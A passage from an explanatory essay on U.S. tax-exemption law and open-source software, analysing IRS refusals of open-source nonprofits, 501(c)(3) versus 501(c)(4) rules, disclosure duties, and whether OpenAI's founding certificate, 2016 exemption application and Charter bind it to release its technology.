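The February 2026 refusal, letter 202607023, concerned patches that let people add features to mobile apps or remove unwanted ones. According to GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026), the IRS again objected to the open licence, in almost identical words. This group also failed the organisational test, because its articles dedicated it to developing, maintaining and promoting open-source software for public use, and the IRS found that this did not limit it to exempt purposes. A founder who wrote openness into the articles to please the IRS could therefore weaken the application.

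A blockchain group whose refusal was published on 26 December 2025 made the same error in its articles. Ezel's *Determination Letter 202552032* shows that the group spent most of its money on code for a network where publishers charged for their content, and the IRS concluded that the group served the publishers' private interests. The anti-censorship letter is a better guide than any of these to how the IRS regards open-source software itself, because the IRS did not accuse that group of paying insiders or having defective articles.

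### How much weight the letters carry

Each of these letters decides only the case of the organisation that applied, and section 6110(k)(3) of the tax code, as Ezel notes, bars anyone from citing them as precedent. The refusal in the anti-censorship case therefore does not bind an AI laboratory, nor can a laboratory demand exemption on the ground that Mozilla received it.

The letters also give a one-sided picture, because the IRS publishes its reasons when it refuses an application but usually approves one with a standard form. In *More 501(c)(3) Rejections*, a commentary on two refusals from 2021, a San Francisco lawyer wrote that the IRS still approved nonprofits offering free software "with some regularity".

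Few refused applicants have challenged the decision. The standards group and the blockchain group both missed the 30-day deadline for a protest, and an applicant that does not protest cannot later ask a court to declare it exempt. But Williamson reports that Brave New Software, another developer of anti-censorship tools, won 501(c)(3) status by protesting an initial refusal. The IRS has thus reached opposite results on two organisations with much the same aim, and no court has decided which result was right.

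### Objections and the IRS's best reply

After the Yorba decision, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, conceded that not every open-source project belongs under section 501(c)(3), but considered it too inflexible to disqualify an organisation because of what third parties might do with its software. Leahey made the same point in Bloomberg Tax with the example of a charity that writes free textbooks for poor schools, which does not lose its exemption when a commercial tutor downloads one. *More 501(c)(3) Rejections* added that the IRS's reasoning, taken literally, would put every 501(c)(3) organisation that produces open-source software in breach.

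The IRS's best argument supports a narrower position than the one in its letters. If free distribution were enough for exemption, a software company could move its programmers into a charity, pay them with deductible donations, and sell support for the software through a related business. Williamson acknowledges that some companies tried this. The IRS therefore has good reason to ask whom the software is for and who profits from it.

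This version of the argument explains why the IRS could approve a medical-records system that any private clinic can use but refuse a photo organiser. It does not fully explain the July 2025 refusal. In that case, the group had named schools, nonprofits and public bodies as its intended users, but the IRS still counted the software against it because others could use it too.

Gniady and Leahey both suggest that the right licence could solve the problem. They argue that private benefit stays incidental if companies that distribute modified versions have to share them. But Yorba used such a licence, the GNU Lesser General Public License, and the IRS still refused Yorba tax exemption. The licence stops a company from closing off the code, but the company can still save money by running the program for free instead of buying one. The IRS named that saving as a private advantage in the anti-censorship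 letter.

### Applying for exemption as an AI laboratory

A laboratory that seeks exemption because it releases its models is making Yorba's argument about a product with even more uses. A general-purpose model can write advertisements or campaign speeches as easily as it can help a student. The laboratory needs an exempt purpose that would qualify it even if it released nothing, and it has three realistic choices.

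Research is the natural basis for tax exemption for most laboratories, and OpenAI relied on it in its 2016 application. The IRS faulted Yorba for not explaining what research it did, what methods it used, or why the research was scientific. A laboratory should be able to name the questions its experiments are meant to answer, and it should publish its findings as well as the model. Releasing the weights can then help show that the results are available to the public.

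An organisation that claims **education** as its purpose must provide courses, workshops or other instruction that is substantial relative to its engineering. A laboratory that spends $20 million on training a model and $200,000 on tutorials would be much like the blockchain group, whose teaching the IRS considered insubstantial compared with its work on code.

**A charitable class of users** would suit a more specialised developer, such as one building a diagnostic model for clinics in poor countries. An open-weight release can make the application harder. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot tell who is using them or for what, and the IRS counted the same lack of knowledge against Yorba. A developer that ran the model on its own computers and admitted only eligible clinics could prove whom it served. It could also publish the weights under a licence that forbids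 commercial use, but that would not be an open-source licence in the ordinary sense.

Whichever purpose it chooses, the laboratory must keep private gain incidental. In 2024 the IRS refused an organisation that ran open AI programming competitions. According to Ezel's *Determination Letter 202422013*, technology companies supplied most of the prize money and gained publicity and access to possible recruits. Ezel's *Determination Letter 202405013* describes another refusal that year, in which a company connected to the applicant's board owned the copyrights in an open-source operating system the applicant helped develop. A nonprofit laboratory that improves a model belonging to its founders' company would face the same objection, even if everyone could download the model.

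The Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI are nonprofits that have published language models along with their weights, training code and data. Both present themselves as research organisations, and the models are products of that research. This fits the first of the three routes, but the purpose each organisation claimed in its IRS application may differ from its public description. Anyone citing either as proof that open release earns exemption should check its application and annual tax returns.

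An organisation that is refused 501(c)(3) status can still publish. Yorba's Jim Nelson said that the foundation would continue and did not need the status to exist, Associations Now reported. Refusal mainly makes fundraising harder, because donors lose their deduction and, according to EFF, foundations and large donors often will not work with a group that lacks the status. A laboratory that has to pay for computing power with grants might therefore never have a model to release.

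## What 501(c)(4) status changes, and what both kinds of organisation must show the public

OpenAI's nonprofit is a 501(c)(3) organisation, not a 501(c)(4). OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that its founders chose 501(c)(3) status because they believed a public charity would best serve their mission. The nonprofit reported the same status in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, after the recapitalisation. Donors can deduct gifts to it, according to *Openai Inc*, ProPublica's page of its tax filings. OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, has neither status.

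The difference matters because the public-availability rule applies only to scientific organisations under section 501(c)(3). A 501(c)(4) organisation faces no equivalent.

### The social welfare test

Section 501(c)(4) covers organisations that are not organised for profit and that operate "exclusively for the promotion of social welfare". The Treasury regulation (1.501(c)(4)-1) requires only that an organisation engage primarily in promoting the common good and general welfare of the people of a community, so "exclusively" is less strict than it sounds, as in section 501(c)(3). Campaigning for or against candidates does not count towards that purpose. An organisation does not qualify if its primary activity is running a social club or doing business with the public as a for-profit company would.

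Neither the statute nor the regulation mentions patents, copyrights, processes, formulae or the publication of research. A laboratory could therefore qualify under section 501(c)(4) and keep all its research secret, as long as its work benefited the community in some other way. For example, a laboratory that used a secret model to issue free flood warnings might qualify, but one that mainly sold access to its model probably would not, because that looks like an ordinary business.

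The table compares the two kinds of organisation.

| | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Usually deductible | Generally not deductible |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the organisation's social welfare purpose |
| Election campaigns | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the primary activity |
| Private benefit | No private inurement; other private benefit must be incidental | No private inurement; the work must benefit a community and not just a private group |
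| Assets on dissolution | Must go to an exempt purpose or a government | No matching federal requirement, though state law may impose one |
| Research results | Public-availability rule for scientific organisations | No equivalent |

Switching to 501(c)(4) status would not by itself free OpenAI's technology from charitable restrictions, because state law would still apply them to the assets OpenAI had built up as a charity.

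### What 501(c)(4) organisations do in AI

In AI, 501(c)(4) organisations mostly try to influence laws and elections. Under the U.S. Treasury regulation on section 501(c)(3), an organisation cannot qualify under that section if its main aim can be achieved only through legislation and it campaigns for that legislation, but it may still qualify under section 501(c)(4). A think tank can avoid this disqualification by doing nonpartisan research and making the results available to the public.

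Public First Action is a typical example. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025. It campaigns for transparency from AI developers and for export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws. The AI company Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and later said that the group could not use the money for election advertisements. By October 2026 the group had spent $23.33 million on primary elections and $1.1 million on general elections.

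A 501(c)(3) organisation could not have spent any of that money on elections, and only a little of it on lobbying. OpenAI's nonprofit uses an optional formula that bases its lobbying limit on its total spending. It spent $7.78 million in 2024, so it could have spent up to $538,765 on lobbying, but it reported no lobbying spending. The formula never allows more than $1 million a year. These limits apply to the nonprofit, and its for-profit company can lobby on its own account.

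Public First Action campaigns about AI models but does not develop them, so it has no weights to release. Its support for transparency does not oblige it to publish anything.

### Owning a large part of a company

Federal law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, and public charities, which have broader support or do particular kinds of work, such as running a school. Under section 4943 of the tax code, a private foundation and its insiders may generally own no more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock together. The limit rises to 35 per cent if unrelated people effectively control the company. Congress introduced the rule in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their businesses. A foundation over the limit owes a tax of 10 per cent of the value of its excess holdings,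 and a further 200 per cent if it does not dispose of them in time.

The rule does not apply to a 501(c)(4) organisation, because only a 501(c)(3) organisation can be a private foundation. The founding family of the clothing company Patagonia took advantage of this in 2022 by giving 98 per cent of the company, all in nonvoting stock, to the Holdfast Collective, a 501(c)(4) organisation.

After the recapitalisation, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, and some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, concludes that it is still a public charity. That status exempts it from the rule that private foundations must pay out 5 per cent of their assets each year, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on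 Edge*. On assets of $130 billion, the payout would be about $6.5 billion a year.

OpenAI counts as publicly supported despite its large stake in one company, because the test is based on an organisation's income over five years, not on the value of what it owns. At least a third of that income generally has to come from the public or from governments. From 2020 to 2024, OpenAI reported $7.69 million in contributions and $1.18 million in investment income, so its public support was 86.75 per cent.

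Gifts from one donor count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the five-year total, or about $177,000 in OpenAI's case, unless the donor is a government or another publicly supported charity. OpenAI excluded nothing under this limit, although it received $5.02 million in contributions in 2023 alone. The money must therefore have come from many smaller donors, governments or publicly supported charities, but the published return does not identify them.

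The Foundation could still lose its classification. The calculation of public support includes dividends but not profits from selling shares. On the 2024 figures, about $14 million more in dividends or interest over the five years would have reduced its public support below a third. It could then have tried to qualify with as little as 10 per cent, but would have needed other evidence that it was publicly supported.

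If the Foundation became a private foundation, it might have to sell some of its shares in OpenAI Group. The sale would transfer part of the company to the buyers without giving the public access to its models.

### What exempt organisations must disclose

Tax exemption does create a duty to disclose some information. Section 6104 of the Internal Revenue Code requires both kinds of organisation to let anyone inspect their application for exemption and their annual return, Form 990. An organisation must keep each return available for three years after its due date. It must provide copies immediately to people who ask in person and within 30 days to people who ask in writing, and it can charge only a reasonable fee for copying and postage. It does not have to fulfil requests for copies if it has made the documents widely available, for example by posting them online.

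Organisations apply for 501(c)(3) status on Form 1023 and for 501(c)(4) status on Form 1024-A. A 501(c)(4) organisation can operate without applying if it notifies the IRS that it exists, so the public may have no application to inspect. A 501(c)(3) organisation must also make public its Form 990-T, the return for the tax on unrelated business income. If a charitable laboratory paid this tax on secret research for a company, the public could see the income but not the research.

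The application is more useful for judging whether an organisation planned to share its technology. When OpenAI applied in 2016, Form 1023 included questions about whether the applicant would own scientific discoveries or other intellectual property, who would hold the rights, whether it would charge fees and how it would distribute the work.

Form 990 mainly covers money, pay and governance. In its return for 2024, OpenAI reported revenue of $691,271, one employee and total assets of $14.7 million. It listed grants of $7.61 million, including $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, and $250,000 to EleutherAI. It also disclosed that Altman received $65,638 in reportable pay from a related organisation, and that three of its current or former officers and directors held profits interests (rights to a share of future profits) in a related organisation.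 It did not report their value. Eight of its nine directors were independent, and the directors elected their own successors.

The same return contains very little about OpenAI's technology. It lists more than a dozen related companies and describes the work of each as "Research and Technology". It does not include their accounts, so it omits the billions of dollars that customers paid for OpenAI's products in 2024. The nonprofit valued its own intangible assets at $233,142 but did not identify them.

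OpenAI described some of its research because Form 990 asks for an organisation's main accomplishments. For 2024, it mentioned early progress on the video model Sora, free access to the model o1-mini, and a method of teaching safety rules to models. For 2023, it cited its technical report on GPT-4. These descriptions show what OpenAI considered important, but a reader would need the code, weights and details of the training methods to reproduce any of the research, and the form does not require an organisation to attach them.

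State officials can see more than the public can. The U.S. Code allows the IRS to give a state attorney general tax records that help enforce state charity law. These records concern the organisation's compliance and finances, and the attorney general cannot freely publish them.

### The protection for trade secrets

An exempt organisation can keep technical secrets out of the documents it must disclose. Under section 6104(a)(1)(D) of the U.S. Code, it can ask the IRS to withhold information in its supporting papers about "any trade secret, patent, process, style of work, or apparatus". The request must be in writing, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 301.6104(a)-5 Withholding of certain information from public inspection*. The IRS must agree if it determines that disclosure would harm the organisation, which can then omit the same information from the copies it gives to the public.

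A laboratory could use this provision if its application described an unpublished training method to show the IRS that its work was scientific. The public would see the rest of the application, but the method could stay secret.

Congress evidently assumed that a tax-exempt organisation could have trade secrets and a legitimate interest in protecting them. The provision that protects them would make little sense if exemption required every organisation to publish its technology, so it is good evidence against the general claim that tax-exempt organisations must share what they develop.

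The provision is weaker evidence about scientific organisations because it applies to all organisations exempt under section 501(c), including trade associations and social clubs, and limits only what the public can see in IRS paperwork. The public-availability rule also covers processes, so a scientific organisation might persuade the IRS to withhold a process from its published application and still have to make that process available to the public to keep its exemption.

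### The documents OpenAI stopped sharing

Organisations also report on Form 990 whether they make their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. Section 6104 does not require them to share all of these. It covers any governing documents filed with the application, but an organisation may have amended them since.

For several years OpenAI told the IRS that it shared these documents. It wrote "Documents available upon request" in its *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for 2018 and gave the same answer for 2021.

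In January 2024, Wired reported that OpenAI had refused to give it most of these documents and had provided only a financial statement that left out most of its operations. A spokesperson said the company's practice since 2022 had been not to distribute additional internal documents. By the 2024 return, OpenAI had changed its answer to "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

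The refusal did not match what OpenAI had told the IRS in earlier returns, but it did not necessarily violate section 6104. The question on the form covers what an organisation did during the tax year, so OpenAI's answer described its practice and did not bind it to continue. An answer that was false when given would be more serious, because an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. Even then, the false statement to the IRS would not give Wired a right to the documents.

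The conflict-of-interest policy remained hard to obtain. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026), which has investigative powers that members of the public lack, asked OpenAI for all its current and previous conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers.

Despite OpenAI's refusal, anyone can order a copy of its founding certificate and any amendments from the state of Delaware. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it had to file the certificate there.

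## What OpenAI's founding documents promised about openness

OpenAI's founding certificate contains one sentence about openness, which states that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Jonathan Levy, who set up the corporation, signed the certificate and filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes copies of the certificate, the first bylaws and the IRS letter recognising OpenAI's tax exemption.

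How much the sentence requires of OpenAI depends on its exact words, and on whether OpenAI later changed them.

### The structure of the purpose clause

The open-source sentence is in the certificate's third article, the purpose clause. The article begins with a general purpose: OpenAI is organised exclusively for "charitable and/or educational purposes" within the meaning of section 501(c)(3). Such wording is common because it helps a corporation pass the organisational test. The article then gives a "specific purpose", which is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The next sentence combines a prediction that the resulting technology will benefit the public with the promise about open source. The article ends by ruling out private gain and allowing any lawful nonprofit activity that furthers the corporation's purposes.

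The article describes funding AI work, but not open source, as the corporation's "specific purpose". OpenAI can therefore argue that open source was only a means of pursuing that purpose. A critic can reply that the whole article is the purpose clause, and that the fifth article "irrevocably" dedicates the corporation's property to the purposes in that clause.

According to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's restructuring, courts in Delaware and California interpret a certificate of incorporation much as they would a contract. A Delaware court gives the words their plain meaning and considers outside evidence, such as the founders' emails, only if the words are ambiguous. A California court will consider outside evidence if it supports a meaning that the words can reasonably bear.

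### The promise, word by word

"Seek to" is a promise to try. Someone who promises to seek a buyer for a house has not promised to sell it. A court could examine whether OpenAI's directors made an honest effort, using board minutes and release policies as evidence. Directors who permanently banned open source to please an investor, without considering the public, would have trouble showing that they had tried to open source the technology. Even if a court found that the directors had made no effort, that finding would not by itself require them to publish any particular model.

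The fifth article is worded more firmly than the commitment to openness. Under it, no part of OpenAI's income or assets "shall ever inure" to the benefit of a director or other private person, and the rule is not qualified by "seek to" or "when applicable".

"Technology" has no "all" or "its" before it, so a laboratory that published some of its software and kept the rest could say it had open-sourced technology. The word is broad enough to include model weights, but OpenAI could argue that "open source" covers only code. A critic could answer that the drafter chose "technology" instead of "software", and that a trained model is the most important technology an AI laboratory produces.

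The phrase "for the public benefit" could explain why OpenAI would share its work, on the assumption that sharing is good for the public, or it could limit the promise to releases that would actually benefit people. These readings differ less in practice than they appear to, because directors who honestly concluded that a release would harm the public could rely on the phrase under either one.

"When applicable" is the vaguest part. On a narrow reading, it excludes only cases where open source makes no sense, such as when a grant to another charity produces no software. Directors would then have to seek to release everything that could be released. On a broad reading, it means "when the directors think it suitable". The narrow reading is closer to the dictionary meaning, since "applicable" suggests a fact about the technology. A drafter who wanted to leave the choice to the directors could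 also have written "when appropriate". But people often use the two words interchangeably, and a court might well find the phrase ambiguous.

The word "distribution" in the specific purpose does not require free distribution or the publication of source code, because a company can also distribute technology by selling it or running it as an online service. A critic could still argue that an organisation that funds the "distribution of technology" can hardly plan to keep all of it to itself.

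A binding promise in a certificate could read, for example, "the corporation shall publish the source code and weights of every model it trains within 90 days of completing it". A court could tell from that sentence who had to act, what they had to publish and by when. OpenAI's certificate makes clear only who has to act.

### Charitable, educational or scientific

The certificate refers to charitable and educational purposes but omits "scientific", which section 501(c)(3) lists separately. OpenAI nonetheless called itself a "scientific research organization" in its California registration, which was signed under penalty of perjury. The difference matters because the public-availability rule applies only to scientific organisations.

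OpenAI could use the certificate to argue that it is a charitable and educational body to which the rule does not apply. The certificate gives this argument some support because it states OpenAI's specific purpose as funding research rather than carrying it out. But the IRS also considers what an organisation does, and OpenAI said in its registration that its goal was to engage in research. The IRS letter of 3 November 2016 does not settle the point, because it recognises OpenAI as exempt under section 501(c)(3) without specifying which of the purposes listed there applies.

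Neither document is conclusive on the tax question. The certificate shows which purposes OpenAI adopted under Delaware law, and the registration describes its activities for a state regulator. An IRS examiner would probably give more weight to the application on which the agency based its approval.

### The 2016 application for exemption

OpenAI made its clearest commitment to openness in that application, which it submitted on 1 September 2016. It told the IRS that sharing its research with the public was central to its mission, according to the Associated Press. It said it would regularly release research results on its website and share the software it developed under open-source licences. It also said it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations.

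The application describes research that is modest by current standards. OpenAI planned to train an AI agent to solve many different games, build a robot for housework, and develop technology that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. The IRS approved the application in nine weeks, far less time than it took to decide Yorba's.

In the application, OpenAI wrote that it "will" share its software, without the certificate's qualifiers "seek to" and "when applicable". It also planned to keep its intellectual property, which is compatible with that promise because open-source developers often keep their copyrights.

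The application is strong evidence of what OpenAI planned in 2016, but describing plans does not oblige an organisation to follow them forever. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that an organisation whose plans change must report the change on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done so. He saw no problem with OpenAI later developing a different structure. If OpenAI had never meant to share its software, the application would have been misleading, which is more serious than a change of plan.

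The application could also help a court interpret the certificate if "when applicable" is ambiguous. OpenAI prepared the application nine months after the certificate, so it is good evidence of how the people running OpenAI understood the phrase. It supports the narrow reading, at least for software, but it is weaker evidence about model weights, because "software it has developed" might mean only the code.

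### The 2018 Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. This is separate from its founding document, the certificate of incorporation, which American lawyers often also call a "charter". OpenAI describes the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, and as a strategy refined over two years. According to the Charter, that mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

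OpenAI was more cautious about openness in the Charter than in the 2016 application, saying that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future. AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, summarises the passage as a commitment to publish research and an acknowledgement that safety and security may limit publication.

The Charter acquired some legal force in 2019, when OpenAI created its capped-profit company. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their financial stakes. Such an agreement would have counted against an investor who complained that OpenAI had given up profits for its mission. Members of the public did not sign these agreements and gained no obvious right to enforce them. Even a successful claim under the Charter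 would not necessarily lead to more publication, because OpenAI says in the Charter that it expects to publish less.

### The mission statements in the annual returns

Exempt organisations describe their mission each year on Form 990. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. In the first, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. It used similar words in the 2017 California registration, but removed this language from its Form 990 for 2018, the year it published the Charter.

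Later changes to the mission statement also moved away from the idea of a shared project. Until 2020, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. In its tax return for 2021, it said it aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself. It added the word "safely" the following year. In the return for 2024, it cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, dropping the reference to safety and the claim to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

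Willison argues that these statements have legal weight because the IRS can use them to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission. That is right for tax purposes, but a new answer on a tax form does not amend a certificate of incorporation. OpenAI amended its certificate in April 2020 to refer to AGI, but its return for that year, signed almost nineteen months after the amendment, still described its goal as advancing "digital intelligence". The wording of its returns did not match the purpose in the amended certificate until the 2024 return.

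### Announcements and the name "OpenAI"

OpenAI's launch announcement and its name are not legal terms, though people often treat them as if they were. OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015, three days after Levy filed the certificate, and said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. The announcement may show what the founders hoped for, and donors may have relied on it, but OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to depart from it. The name has even less legal force, because "Open" does not identify anything that OpenAI has to release, and a company may keep a name that no longer describes it well.

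The founders' other remarks have the same limits. Not for Private Gain quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman proposed a structure where "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". In 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, told Congress that OpenAI thought the technology belonged to everyone. Both remarks are consistent with publishing the technology, but also with a charity holding it and using it for everyone's benefit. A Delaware court would consider them only if it found the certificate ambiguous.

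Even specialists can confuse the documents. In a letter asking California's attorney general to investigate whether to seek OpenAI's dissolution, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen quoted the description of OpenAI's activities in the California registration and called it the nonprofit's "express purpose". That description is OpenAI's entry under "primary activity", and the registration form's suggested source for the entry is the application for tax exemption. The express purpose is in the certificate attached to the form and is worded differently.

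### The amended certificate of 2020

OpenAI filed an amended certificate on 23 April 2020, according to the letter Not for Private Gain. The letter quotes OpenAI's purpose in the certificate as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and notes that the certificate still rules out private gain. The quoted purpose does not mention open source, but the letter quotes only part of the certificate. The full text, which can be ordered from Delaware, would show whether a weaker promise about sharing technology survived.

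A researcher who checked only OpenAI's tax return for 2020, the year of the amendment, would conclude that its governing documents had not changed. Organisations report on Form 990 whether they have made significant changes to these documents since filing their previous return, and OpenAI answered "No" for 2020. That answer may have been correct, because OpenAI should have reported the amendment in its 2019 return if it filed that return after April 2020.

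The table sets out the main texts in order.

| Date | Document | Position on openness | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | Will seek to open source technology "when applicable" | Sets the corporation's purpose |
| September 2016 | Application for exemption | Will release results and share software under open-source licences | Describes plans to the IRS |
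| August 2017 | California registration | Wants to share plans and capabilities openly | Describes activities to a state regulator |
| 2018 | OpenAI Charter | Will publish research, but less as safety and security concerns grow | States principles, which investors later agreed to put first |
| April 2020 | Amended certificate | No mention of open source in the quoted purpose | Changes the corporation's purpose |
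| November 2025 | Form 990 for 2024 | No mention of openness in the mission statement | Describes the mission to the IRS |

### Who may change the purpose

OpenAI's directors could amend its certificate. Under the 2016 bylaws, the corporation's members voted on any amendment, and the directors were the only members. (Under the certificate, OpenAI had no members, but the directors would decide either way.) The 2017 registration lists three directors, Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, any two of whom could have outvoted the third. Neither the certificate nor the bylaws required the consent of donors or the public, and neither gave the open-source sentence special protection.

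A corporation can more easily adopt a new purpose for its future work than apply its existing property to that purpose. *Not for Private Gain* quotes the rule that a charity must use contributions only for the purposes for which it received them in trust. The directors of a cancer charity, for example, could not amend its certificate and spend existing donations on an opera house, even though opera is also a recognised charitable cause.

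The law allows exceptions. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, a charity may be justified in changing its purpose if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. It must then direct its assets to purposes reasonably close to the original. Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, similarly argue that a nonprofit may abandon the purposes governing its assets only in extraordinary circumstances. Both articles concern OpenAI's later plan to remove the company from the nonprofit's control, but the same principle would apply to the 2020 amendment.

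The principle could affect most of the money OpenAI received as a charity. OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain. Subtracting the contributions it reported for 2020 to 2024 leaves about $123 million, which must have arrived before 2020, while the original certificate was in force.

Whether the open-source promise still applies to that money depends on whether the promise was a purpose or a means. If it was a purpose, OpenAI would have needed a good reason to abandon it for assets it already held. It could hardly have claimed in 2020 that publishing code had become impossible, although it might have argued that publishing its most capable models had become dangerous. If the promise was a means of benefiting the public, the directors could choose a better one without changing the purpose. The label "specific purpose" in the certificate supports the second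 view.

Even if the old wording still binds the old assets, its qualifications also apply. A donor from 2017 could insist that OpenAI seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable, but could not use the 2020 amendment to make that promise unconditional.

The parties also disagree about how far OpenAI's assets are held in trust. In *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations argued that OpenAI had let its charitable assets be diverted for private profit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replied that these assets were mainly its financial interests in the capped-profit company, and that it had always dedicated those interests to charitable purposes. OpenAI also disputed that early donations had created an enforceable charitable trust. Musk separately claims that his own gifts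 carried an open-source term, which would depend on the terms of those gifts as well as on the certificate.

Under OpenAI's first bylaws, the corporation kept "complete control and discretion" over how it used contributions, unless the board decided otherwise in a particular case. This supports OpenAI on ordinary donations. But the bylaws also acknowledge that a charitable trust might restrict particular funds, so a donor who had negotiated a specific restriction might still be able to enforce it.

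### How much discretion the directors have

Directors of a charity have less freedom than directors of an ordinary company. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers, so directors cannot authorise it. *Not for Private Gain* relied on the case to argue that OpenAI's nonprofit could not give up control of the company.

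The test is harder to apply to secrecy. If the directors withheld a model because their researchers warned that criminals could use it to attack hospitals, the decision would advance the goal of public benefit, at least in their honest judgement. The bylaws also protect directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or outside experts. A court could much more easily find a threat to the charity's goals if, solely to raise the value of an investor's shares, the directors agreed never to publish any research, because they would have put a private interest ahead of the public's.

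Between these extremes, directors have considerable discretion. They might reasonably publish a paper, release a small model or offer free access to a large one, and the 2015 certificate does not rank these options. The 2020 purpose leaves even more to their judgement, because it specifies a result but no method.

### Duty or aspiration

The case for a duty begins with the drafter's choice to put the open-source sentence in the purpose clause rather than leave openness to a press release. The drafter also dedicated OpenAI's property irrevocably to the purposes in that clause. Courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, and a promise that directors could ignore whenever they liked would have none. The word "will" is a commitment, and "applicable" most naturally refers to whether a technology can be open-sourced. OpenAI then told the IRS without qualification that it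 would share its software, and it collected most of its donations while the sentence was in force. On this reading, OpenAI had to release its technology unless it had a reason connected with the public benefit not to, and wanting more revenue did not qualify.

The argument that the open-source sentence states only an aspiration relies on its qualifications. The drafter used "shall" for the ban on private gain but "will seek to" for open source. The sentence has no deadline and does not identify which technology it covers. It makes public benefit part of the promise, and under the bylaws the board judges what benefits the public. The directors could also amend the sentence without asking anyone outside OpenAI, which would be surprising if the founders had meant to give the public a firm right.

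The text better supports the second reading, which still gives the sentence some effect. While the 2015 wording was in force, the directors had to consider open source in good faith and could reject it only for a reason consistent with the charity's purpose. A court could have set aside a decision they made for private gain or without considering the public at all. But it would have had little basis for ordering them to publish a particular model's weights, because the certificate does not mention weights or specify which technology to release.

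The April 2020 amendment made a claim based on the certificate even harder to make. For anything OpenAI has developed with money it received after the amendment, a critic has to show that secrecy is incompatible with ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. For earlier assets, the critic can still invoke the 2015 promise, but has to show that it was a purpose in its own right and that it survived the amendment.

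## Which part of OpenAI owns the technology

A nonprofit can release a model only if it owns the model or can make the owner release it. OpenAI's nonprofit promised in 2015 to seek to open source technology, but since 2019 a separate for-profit company has developed OpenAI's models. That company, now OpenAI Group PBC, very probably owns them too. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit would "enjoy access to" the company's intellectual property after the recapitalisation, and an owner would not need to be given access. The nonprofit's tax return for 2024 is consistent with this, since it reported only one employee and very few intangible assets. The contracts that assign the patents, code and weights would be better evidence than either document.

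### The structure OpenAI adopted in 2019

By 2018 OpenAI's directors had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power the organisation needed. According to OpenAI's letter, training GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 two years earlier. In 2019 the directors set up OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company that could raise money from investors and offer its staff a share of the profits.

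The nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company through OpenAI GP LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary with the power to manage it, so the nonprofit's board had the final say over the business. Investors and employees held rights to profits but did not run the company. OpenAI later moved the business into a limited liability company (LLC), in which Microsoft held a non-voting minority stake.

The company's operating agreement, the contract that governed it, said that the company's duty to the nonprofit's mission and to the principles in the OpenAI Charter takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025), a second letter from critics of the restructuring. OpenAI also warned investors that the company might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research.

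When OpenAI announced the structure, it said that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors.

These terms made it easier for OpenAI to release a model. If the directors had published valuable weights because they believed the mission required it, an investor would have had little basis to complain about lost profits. But the agreement did not oblige the directors to release anything.

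### What the nonprofit transferred, and for what price

According to OpenAI's letter, the nonprofit gave "certain assets" to the new company in 2019 and received a capped stake in return, in addition to its right to all profits above the caps. OpenAI wrote that the stake represented the assets' fair market value, according to an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested. It did not list the assets or state their dollar value.

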